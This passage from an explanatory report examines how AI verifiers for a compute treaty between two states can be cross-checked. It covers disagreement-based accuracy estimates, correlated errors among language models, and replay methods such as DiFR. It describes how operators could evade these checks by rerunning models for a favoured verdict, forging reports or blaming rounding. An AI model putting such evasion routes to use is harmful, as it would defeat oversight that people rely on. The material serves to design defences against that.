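Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new files) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old files) + b.

If the pairs give a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, a verifier that is 95% accurate on old files should be about 88% accurate on new ones.

Baek and colleagues tested the idea on more than 20 shifts with hundreds of networks. In the eight cases where the points fell on a line, the estimated accuracy was off by about 2 percentage points or less, except in one case where it was off by 4. On satellite images from new regions and years, the estimates were off by 1.3 points on average, compared with 9 when disagreement was treated as the error rate. The pattern broke down for images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, where the estimates were off by about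 5 points. In both cases the agreement points were scattered too, so a user could have seen the problem without having the right answers. The two lines matched only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why they match.

Later work has mostly found limits. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) replaced the count of differing answers with measures that compare the models' full probabilities. On 22 mild corruptions of photographs where the line pattern was strong, one of these measures, the Hellinger distance, gave the best estimate in 17. But over all the corruptions of one dataset, including those with a weak pattern, the plain count had the lower median error. The line pattern faded for every measure as calibration got worse, so this method too relies on models that do not become badly overconfident.

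*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test so far, is less encouraging. It compared ten methods of predicting accuracy without knowing the right answers, including agreement between models, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods did well on artificial corruptions such as added fog or blur, which earlier researchers had used most often, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as photographs from new cameras, places or groups of people. A new kind of data centre is a natural shift, so A and B should treat an estimate of this sort as a rough guide at best.

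Disagreement within a model may stop being a useful signal on unfamiliar inputs, even when the model remains fairly accurate. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a content-moderation system in which the spread among a model's scores for separate attributes of a comment indicated how much human raters would disagree about it. The paper then tested the system on comments from another platform, and on hate speech instead of toxicity. The model still classified the comments fairly well, scoring 0.81 (0.5 is chance), but the spread predicted the raters' disagreement hardly better than chance, at 0.52. A treaty body that checked only whether its verifiers were still accurate at new sites would miss such a failure.

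### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

Estimating a model's errors on unfamiliar inputs first requires recognizing that the inputs are unfamiliar. The standard tool is the *deep ensemble*, a group of neural networks that differ only in their random seeds. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed in 2017 that averaging the members' probabilities gives better-calibrated predictions. Researchers hoped that the members would also disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, where their shared training data no longer constrain them. According to *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues found that deep ensembles generally gave the best uncertainty estimates, but that every method's estimates got worse as the inputs shifted further from the training data.

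Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, then questioned whether disagreement was responsible for the benefit. Committees of five networks did disagree more on unfamiliar images, but each member also made less certain predictions on them. When the paper compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain, the extra disagreement nearly vanished, so the members' own uncertainty accounted for almost all of the warning that an image was unfamiliar.

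Abe and colleagues also compared a committee of four networks with one larger network of similar accuracy. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. Committees did no better on shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data would predict, even when their members had different designs. The researchers consider committees a convenient way to improve accuracy but warn against treating disagreement as a reliable measure of uncertainty when nobody can check the answers.

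For A's engineers this is a good reason to build one large verifier instead of five small ones, but it is a weaker objection to comparing A's verifiers with B's. The experimental results depend on each network reporting its own uncertainty honestly, and A can't assume that of a verifier that B built. A single larger model would also need a sponsor, and the other state would have the same reason to distrust it. Disagreement between the two states' verifiers is useful here mainly because neither state controls both.

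Ginsberg and colleagues deliberately train models to disagree. Their test, the *Detectron*, checks whether a model's training data determine the answers on a new batch of cases. It trains new models to match the original on its training data but contradict it on the new batch. If the training data determine the answers for cases like these, the new models can't do both and end up agreeing with the original. If they do disagree, the original's answers on the batch were partly arbitrary, because other models that fit the training data equally well give different ones.

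Matching the original model on its training cases must take priority over contradicting it on the new ones, so each contradiction has a weight of 1/(N + 1) for a batch of N new cases. With ten new cases, contradicting the original on all ten counts for 10/11 as much as matching it on one training case. A second set of models is then trained the same way, but with fresh cases of the familiar kind in place of the new ones, and a statistical test compares the two disagreement rates. On images and tables of data, this method, called the Detectron, beat earlier methods, especially when only about ten new cases were available. An older approach needed around 200 cases to detect artificial changes to images with confidence.

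The test is meant to ignore harmless changes. If new sites differ only in the layout of their registers and A's verifier handles any layout, the new models should be unable to disagree. Without right answers, however, a test can detect changes in the inputs but not in what they mean. Suppose B learned to run forbidden training at low power, so that the readings looked like those of a site under repair. The files would look familiar and the verifiers might all agree, even though the right verdict had changed.

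### Flagging a single answer

Hamidieh and colleagues compared several models' answers to catch mistakes that one model makes confidently. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found a cheaper comparison, in which a second model only reads the first model's answer and writes nothing. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each possible next one. The second model reads the question and the answer once, and the method records the probability p that it gave to each token of the answer. The score, called *cross-model perplexity*, is

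exp(−average of ln p).

The score is high when the second model gave low probabilities to the tokens in the first model's answer. It is 2 if every token got a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token got 0.01. In one example, the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gives "1942" a low probability.

Gorbett and Jana tested cross-model perplexity on seven models with between 270 million and 8 billion weights, in pairs where the second model was at least about as accurate as the first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, cross-model perplexity scored 0.73 on average at ranking wrong answers above right ones, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty, and it scored higher in 12 of 15 pairs. With OLMo-7B as the first model and Qwen-7B as the second, it scored 0.90, while OLMo-7B's own uncertainty was no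 better than chance. The best second models were often the same size as the first but from a different developer, and a larger gap in ability did not help.

The results were weaker elsewhere. On school arithmetic, cross-model perplexity scored 0.62, against 0.58 for the first model's own uncertainty. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the model's own uncertainty did slightly better (0.78 against 0.75), and a more capable reader clearly helped. For one pair of almost equally accurate models, cross-model perplexity fell to 0.42 on trivia, worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to readers that share the first model's mistakes and so assign them low perplexity.

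They also tried letting the second model answer the question itself and checking whether the two answers matched. This was better on every benchmark:

| Method | Multiple choice | Trivia with text | Trivia without text | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model reads the answer (perplexity) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model writes its own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model says whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

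These figures cover only the pairs with a clear difference in accuracy. Using perplexity saves computation, because a model needs much less of it to read an answer than to write one. That saving matters to a company with millions of queries a day but not to a treaty body with 320 files a year, so the verifiers should judge every file independently, as they do in the example. Judging by the bottom row, asking one verifier whether another's verdict is right would be a poor substitute for independent judgment.

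The models in this experiment are small by the standards of late 2026, and trivia questions are very different from treaty files. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested something closer to a verifier's judgement by asking four language models to decide which rules a program could check. On clear-cut material they agreed almost perfectly, with a κ of 0.92 to 0.99 (κ is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement). On 231 conditions taken from regulatory texts, κ fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one model dissented on 65% of the conditions from the European Union's AI Act and on 52% of those from the rules for American stockbrokers. The models set different thresholds for what a program could check, much as A's and B's verifiers might reach different judgements if their instructions set different burdens of proof.

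When all four models agreed that a program could check a rule, they were right about 97% of the regulatory conditions. They were right about only 83% of a set of rules governing AI agents, because they all wrongly judged the same rules to be checkable. Unanimous agreement may therefore be much more reliable on one kind of text than on another, and the vote alone doesn't show the difference.

With that many disputed cases, someone must decide how experts should spend their time. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a procedure for researchers who use language models to sort large amounts of text into categories. Several models label the same texts, and the researchers compute the vote entropy of each text. For each category, they then average the entropy of the texts that at least one model put there. Experts divide their effort among the categories according to these averages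 and revise the written instructions for them. A and B could do the same with the clauses of the treaty. If most disagreements involve the clause on adapting finished models, rewriting the verifiers' instructions for that clause would probably settle more files than arguing over them one by one.

### When the disagreement rate doubles

Suppose that A's and B's verifiers usually disagree on 24 of the 320 files, or 7.5%. Then both states start building liquid-cooled data centres, which were absent from both verifiers' training data, and the next year the verifiers disagree on 48 files. At the old rate, the count would typically differ from 24 by about five, so chance alone would very rarely produce such a jump.

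A breakdown by type of site is more informative than the total. Suppose 120 of the files are for liquid-cooled sites, and the verifiers disagree on 33 of these (27.5%) and on 15 of the other 200 (7.5%, as before). The verifiers are working as well as before on familiar sites, and the problem is limited to the new ones. Very small groups would be misleading, though. With only 20 new files, a doubling from 7.5% would mean three disputes instead of one or two, and three or more would occur about 19% of the time with no change in the verifiers.

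On the 120 new files, the two verifiers have made at least 33 errors between them, so one of them has made at least 17. To estimate its own verifier's errors, A can train a second copy on separate data. If the two copies disagree on 18 of the 120 files, A's verifier is probably wrong on about 18. B's verifier would then be wrong on at least 15, since the two verifiers' errors add up to at least 33. But models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar cases, so A's estimate may be too low. If A's verifier is actually wrong on 30 files, the minimum for B's falls to 3. B's diplomats would therefore be right to reject an argument that relies on A's estimate of its own accuracy.

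Agreement-on-the-line can check that estimate, but it requires more than the three treaty verifiers. They form only three pairs, and three points can fall near a line by chance. Each state would have to train several versions of its verifier, or save copies at different stages of one training run, which Baek and colleagues found works almost as well.

The probabilities help inspectors decide which of the 33 disputed files to investigate first. When a verdict is a single word, its cross-model perplexity is 1 divided by the probability that the other verifier assigned to that word. If B's verifier returns "compliant" and A's assigned that word a probability of 10%, the score is 10. If A's assigned it 48%, the score is about 2, and the verifiers barely disagree. Inspectors should probably start with the highest scores, and each file they settle also becomes a training example for the new type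 of site.

They should also check a random sample of 30 of the other 87 new files, because agreement between two verifiers that have never seen a liquid-cooled site is weak evidence that both are right. If nine of the 87 shared verdicts were wrong, the sample would miss all nine only about 2% of the time.

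## Errors that all the models share

A's and B's verifiers agree on 87 liquid-cooled sites and differ on 33. The 87 are the harder problem, because comparing verdicts cannot reveal a *shared error*, a mistake that several models make in the same way. How much A and B can conclude from agreement depends on how common shared errors are, which researchers have now measured for several hundred language models.

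### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. It used answers from 349 models on HuggingFace's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. On HELM, where questions have three wrong options, pairs of models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

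When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same option more often if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, design and size. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. The models date from around 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.2.

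Kim and colleagues had one model grade others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. If the joint team's verifier were used to settle disagreements between the other two, and B's verifier were the best of the three, the joint team's verifier would count some of B's correct dissents as errors.

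*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how far to trust a model that keeps giving the same answer. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In 77% of the runs on these questions, the largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, and 36% of its highly consistent answers were wrong.

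On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain these errors. Some of its consistency came from the order of the options, since its majority answer kept the same content for only 56% of questions when Ding shuffled the options. A few questions may also have wrong answer keys, which would make correct answers look wrong.

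GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and got only about half of these questions right, so Ding ran a smaller check on three newer models from Anthropic. Among their highly consistent answers, 43% were wrong for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Sonnet got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as expected if they had chosen independently, each with its own preferences among the wrong options. GPT-4.1 and Opus chose the same wrong option on 6 of 12 such questions, too few to rule out chance.

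Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting on 305 multiple-choice questions. The fifteen models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 90.5%, while a majority vote of all fifteen reached only 84.3%. The average model was right 75% of the time. Fifteen models with that accuracy and unrelated errors would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The vote fell short because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

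Some shared errors occur because all the models lack the same information. Two of the hardest questions relied on a government resolution that nobody had given the models, and another concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data. Likewise, if inspectors leave a repair log out of a file, all three verifiers lack it, even if different developers built them.

### How many verifiers there really are

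The *effective number* of verifiers translates a group whose errors overlap into the number of fully independent verifiers that would be worth as much. It depends on the correlation r between two verifiers' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same files. Suppose inspectors have settled 120 files, and A's and B's verifiers were each wrong on 12 of them. Unrelated errors would coincide on about one file. If they coincide on eight, then

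r = (8/120 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.63.

For n verifiers with an average correlation of r between pairs, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the fact that averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, while correlation reduces this gain. Three verifiers with an assumed correlation r of 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula describes averaged errors and is exact for raw errors only if all the verifiers' errors have the same variance. It measures redundancy and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

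The 60% that Kim and colleagues found is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The correlation instead measures how often both are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong verifiers always agree, so the treaty's equivalent of the 60% would be 100% even if the verifiers' errors were unrelated.

The same amount of disagreement can mean different numbers of errors, depending on the correlation. Suppose A's and B's verifiers have the same error rate and disagree on 24 of the 320 files. The table shows how many errors are consistent with that count.

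| Correlation of errors | Files each verifier gets wrong | Files both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.4 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 34 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 68 |

Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. Suppose three verifiers are each wrong on 10% of files. If their errors are independent, about one unanimous verdict in 700 is wrong. Now suppose that on 60% of files all three return the same verdict for the same reasons, right or wrong, and that their errors are independent on the rest. The correlation between any two verifiers' errors is then 0.6, and about one unanimous verdict in 15 is wrong.

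Several 2026 studies measured how strongly errors correlate among language models that judge or classify material. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families took a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked product data for online shops, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, although the panel did beat each individual judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models picked the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so the six were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges. Small models share errors too. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), their errors correlated at 0.59 on rough numerical estimates, so thirty answers from different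 models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

Reading a file again with the same verifier adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by one model gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Repeated readings therefore show how stable a verdict is, but help little in deciding whether it is right.

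Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in one pool were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer, and the gap remained when the pool contained only one model per company. With only 16 such questions, the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper then extended its measurements to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies have since released stronger models, and if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, the errors of these newer models will overlap at least as much.

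### What disagreement can and cannot show

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which disagreement within a committee reveals, and an invisible part, which it cannot. They start from a model's *loss*, a penalty that is higher when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Some loss is unavoidable because the next word is partly random. The rest, for a well-calibrated model, is epistemic uncertainty:

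average member's avoidable loss = (average member's loss − committee's loss) + committee's avoidable loss.

The first term on the right is the visible part of the error, which is zero when all the members agree. The second is the error of the committee's pooled prediction, which includes every error that the members share.

Squared errors split in the same way and are easier to follow. Suppose the best possible verifier would put the probability of a violation at 0.9 for some file, while the three treaty verifiers return 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their average squared distance from 0.9 is 0.097. Their spread around their average of 0.6 accounts for 0.007 of this, and the squared distance from 0.6 to 0.9 accounts for the other 0.09. Someone who had only the three probabilities could calculate the first part, about 7% of the error, but not the second.

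Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the visible and invisible parts of the uncertainty in several families of open models and in small models of their own. They mostly compared pairs or triples of models that differed only in their random seeds or modestly in their training. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. For pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, a tenfold increase in the number of weights cut the visible part by about a quarter and the invisible part by nearly half. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement reveals a larger share of the uncertainty.

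Even so, a committee of this kind would reveal only a modest share of the epistemic uncertainty. Extending the researchers' curves to models with a trillion weights gives central estimates of 13% to 33%, depending on the model family. These figures rely on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which nobody knows exactly. Plausible alternatives widen the range to between 10% and 42%. If the unavoidable loss were zero, the visible share would fall as models grow in the public families where the researchers checked this.

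### How disagreement can vanish while uncertainty remains

The split above is an average over ordinary text. On some kinds of cases, disagreement can fall to zero while the models still lack knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a two-region example.

In treaty terms, suppose the regions are air-cooled and liquid-cooled sites. All the training files concern air-cooled sites, where each site's right verdict is random, with "violation" and "compliant" equally likely. The right verdict is the same at every liquid-cooled site, and a single hidden coin toss decided which one it is. No number of files on air-cooled sites can reveal the result of that toss. The best forecast for a liquid-cooled site is therefore a 0.5 probability of violation. Every well-trained verifier gives this forecast, so their disagreement, measured as mutual information,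 is zero.

Yet the verifiers lack a full bit of information about liquid-cooled sites. This uncertainty is epistemic rather than aleatoric, because knowing the result of the hidden toss would eliminate it. More training data of the usual kind can never remove it, but inspecting one liquid-cooled site would remove it completely.

Young's theorem covers any problem in which training brings every run close to the same best forecast. In such problems, disagreement tends to zero for a committee of any size, while the epistemic uncertainty does not change. Young also ran the experiment with a hidden toss that determined only 90% of the answers in the second region, so the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits. In committees of eight small networks, the measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits as Young trained them 3,000 times longer. A committee that reflected the real state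 of knowledge would have had half its members forecasting 0.1 and half forecasting 0.9. Training instead moves every member toward 0.5, because that forecast has a lower expected penalty than a confident guess.

Young also studied simple linear models with more weights than training examples, where disagreement depended on the size of the random starting weights and could be far above or far below the true uncertainty. Practical committees fall between the two cases. The two-region example is also extreme because it has no training data from the second region. If a small share of the files come from there, uncertainty does fall, but a smaller share means more files are needed. If one file in a hundred came from a liquid-cooled site, a few dozen files would teach the verifiers almost nothing about liquid cooling. Young advises distinguishing uncertainty that requires more data from uncertainty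 that requires different data.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes another way for disagreement to disappear. If two committees of models draw their members from the same population and each reports only its average prediction, the two averages converge as the committees grow, even if the members disagree as much as ever. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into committees in several ways, from 24 single networks to two committees of 12. Larger committees disagreed less with one another about photographs of house numbers, which were unlike their training images, and their disagreement became a slightly worse signal that an image was unfamiliar.

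Kirsch suggests that a single large network may behave like a committee, averaging many internal parts into one answer. In tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less with one another, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then split one wide network into ten smaller ones and recovered most of the disagreement that a real committee of ten would show. The result fits the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it.

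These findings are compatible. Kirsch explains why disagreement may shrink as models grow, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find that the remaining error shrinks faster on average. Young's example shows why that average may not hold for a kind of file missing from the training data. If A and B both upgraded to larger verifiers and their disagreements dropped from 24 files to 12, they could not tell from the drop alone how much the verifiers had improved. They would also need to lower any disagreement threshold for starting an investigation, because they would rarely reach the old one.

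### What separate training histories can do

A and B would probably train their verifiers on much the same public text, treaty guidance and records of joint inspections. They might also adapt the same openly available model, which would remove much of the remaining independence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the effect of shared training by splitting one training run into several copies, each of which saw the remaining data in a different order. Splitting halfway through removed about 63% of the disagreement that fully separate runs would show, and splitting with a tenth of the training left would remove about 82%. Adapting a model by training only a small set of added weights reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Penalising the copies for agreeing increased their disagreement, but mainly by making each model worse.

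Using models from different companies sometimes helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. At those correlations, three verifiers would be worth about 1.5 and 1.8 independent ones, respectively. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also found no clear effect of family. Its possible explanations for the shared error include similar training text, the construction of the questions and mistakes in the answer key, though removing the suspected answer-key mistakes changed the shared error only slightly.

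Measured differences between models may predict shared errors better than the names of the companies that made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions, since texts with similar patterns compress better together than apart. After correcting for character frequency, it checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failures and the least similar 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models could therefore roughly halve the shared failures in excess of chance, but not eliminate them.

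Weaker models offer more independent evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of its open-weight judges, but warns that more independent evidence doesn't always produce the most accurate majority vote. A weaker fourth verifier might therefore be more useful to A and B as an alarm than as a voter. Its dissent from a unanimous verdict could send the file to inspectors without changing the tally.

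Published correlations between models' errors may not hold for treaty files. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model across 62 tasks. The other models were developed independently, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.90. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which scored forecasts on 568 questions, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. A and B would need to measure the correlation themselves on files for which inspectors know the answer, and measure it again when a new kind of site appears.

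*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. If inspectors' errors were similarly correlated, at 0.2, a panel of three would count as 2.1 independent judges. Adding a fourth verifier to three with a correlation of 0.6 would raise the effective number only from 1.36 to 1.43. The money for another verifier would probably be better spent on having inspectors check more of the unanimous files.

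Training the models separately also cannot correct faulty evidence. If the power meter at B's data centre reads too low, every verifier receives the same false reading, and even fully independent models could agree on the wrong verdict. Only a second source of evidence, such as a meter that A's inspectors install themselves, would reveal the error.

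## First check: did the declared model really produce the verdict?

B's verifier cleared the disputed data centre, but the other two did not. Before studying B's model for faults or bias, investigators should confirm that all three verifiers judged the same material and that B's declared model produced the recorded verdict. The first checks take minutes. The last check, *replay*, involves running the declared model again on the recorded input to see whether it gives the recorded output.

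### The same file, rules and instructions

Each operator can compute a *digest* of everything its verifier read (the file, the treaty text and the written instructions). This short string of characters changes if any character of the text changes, so matching digests show that two verifiers read the same thing. If the states allow their verifiers different instructions, each digest should match one computed with the instructions that state declared.

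Small differences in setup can make the same model give different outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 model inserts the current date into the instructions. In tests that ran over two days, the date line produced differences on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, Alimoğlu (2026) ran a model through a program that silently loaded settings from the computer it was on. Two honest runs of the same question then scored 0.95 apart on a scale where 0 means the same meaning, as if the answers were unrelated.

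The software around the model needs checking too. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave one model the same school arithmetic problems with different limits on answer length. It got 0.08% right with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the short limit cut off nearly every answer before the result. In another test, the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on which of three programs extracted the final answer from the same text. If a verifier's report ended "the evidence does not show that the site is compliant", a program that only searched for the word "compliant" would record the opposite verdict.

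### Asking the same verifier again

Investigators can then run B's verifier on the file 20 times with a new random seed each time. If it returns "compliant" every time, the recorded verdict is typical of the model. If it never returns "compliant", the model's chance of giving that verdict is probably below 14%, since a model with a 14% chance would give a different verdict in all 20 runs only about 5% of the time.

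A dishonest operator could get around this check by running the verifier repeatedly and submitting only the verdict they want. If the verifier returns "compliant" on a close file 30% of the time, an operator who runs it five times has an 83% chance of getting that verdict at least once, and can delete the other runs. The submitted verdict is a real output of the declared model, so later repetitions will look consistent with it. A and B can prevent this by jointly drawing the random seed for each file after both have lodged their models, so that only one run counts.

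Rerunning the model also fails to catch most plausible forgeries. Alimoğlu's test compared a recorded answer with five fresh ones and accepted it if the median distance in meaning stayed under a fixed limit. The test accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs that answered different questions, but it also accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the same question. More reruns did not help, because they give a more precise estimate of the typical distance without making the limit stricter. Setting a separate limit for each question, based on how much the honest answers to it varied, caught 19 of the 29.

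### Why an honest replay can differ

Replaying the declared model with the same input and random seed often fails to reproduce its report, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can vary between runs. Without that variation, a replay should be enough to show whether the declared model wrote the report.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows how the order of addition can change a result in a 16-bit number format that AI chips use. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, the exact result, −65,503, doesn't fit the format and rounds to −65,504, so the final sum is 0. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it is processing at once. Another short calculation gave 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.002 on another.

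Such differences matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied, because a tiny change can flip the choice and alter the text that follows. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of NVIDIA chip, always taking the most likely token. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the chips. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) found that only 16 of 20 repeated runs matched token for token, even on one machine.

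The verdict usually stays the same even when the text changes. When Verma switched a common time-saving feature on and off, the text changed on 34% to 47% of arithmetic problems, but a right answer became wrong on only 1% to 2%. If treaty files behaved the same way, the verdict would change from right to wrong on about three to six of the 320 files a year. B's officials could therefore truthfully blame rounding for a failed replay, but they could also blame it after altering the verdict. Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could exploit this excuse.

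### Replay that tolerates rounding

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to measure whether the differences are larger than rounding would produce. The name stands for "divergence from reference". It relies on how a language model picks its words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the software adds a random amount to each and picks the highest total:

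total for token i = raw score of i + T × random amount for i,

where T, the *temperature*, sets how much chance matters. The random amounts come from the seed, so a checker with the same seed can regenerate them. The check works as follows:

1. The checker feeds the recorded input and the recorded report through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the raw scores at every position. Because the copy reads the recorded text and does not write its own, one early difference cannot derail the rest.
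2. The checker adds the regenerated random amounts and finds the token that the copy would have picked at each position.
3. Each token gets a score. It is 0 if the copy would have picked the recorded token. Otherwise it is the gap between the total of the copy's choice and the total of the recorded token.
4. The checker caps very large gaps, so that a few freak tokens don't dominate, and averages the scores over many tokens.
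5. If the average exceeds a threshold, the checker raises an alarm. The threshold comes from runs known to be honest, including runs on other acceptable chips.

Suppose the copy's totals at one position are 8.30 for "idle" and 8.25 for "repair", and B's report has "repair". Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.05, but a gap of 6 would be much harder to explain.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models, with about a million tokens per setting. The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check. Scores are the area under the detection curve where false alarms stay below 1%, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect detection.

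| What the operator changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Working memory rounded to 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first row matters most for catching an operator who reruns a verifier until it gives the desired verdict, because each rerun needs a different seed. The temperature change went undetected because honest runs on different chips already varied by as much. When the checker used the same chips and software as the operator, it could detect that change too, using a few thousand tokens. None of these experiments swapped in an entirely different model, but a different model should diverge more than a compressed copy of the same one.

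A variant of the method compares compressed records of the model's internal numbers and can detect the 4-bit copy from two tokens. Its serious weakness here is that a match shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. An operator could write a false report by hand, run it through the declared model and hand over records that match perfectly.

### How many tokens to replay

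A simplified version of the test counts the tokens on which the checker's copy disagrees with the report and ignores the size of the gaps. With the two smaller models Karvonen and colleagues tested, honest reports matched the copy on about 99% of tokens, and reports from the 4-bit version matched on about 92%. In 300 tokens, roughly 225 words, an honest report should contain about 3 mismatches and a report from the 4-bit version about 24. The table assumes that mismatches occur independently, which is somewhat optimistic because they may cluster in difficult passages.

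| Tokens replayed | Mismatches that raise an alarm | Honest reports flagged | Altered reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 or more | 0.3% | 9% |
| 200 | 7 or more | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 12 or more | 0.006% | 0.2% |

With 200 tokens per report, B's honest verifier would trigger one or two false alarms a year over 320 files. With 300 tokens and the higher threshold, it would trigger one about every 50 years. Detecting subtler changes takes more text. The version with 8-bit working memory matched on about 97% of tokens, and detecting it 98% of the time would take about 1,500 tokens at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000.

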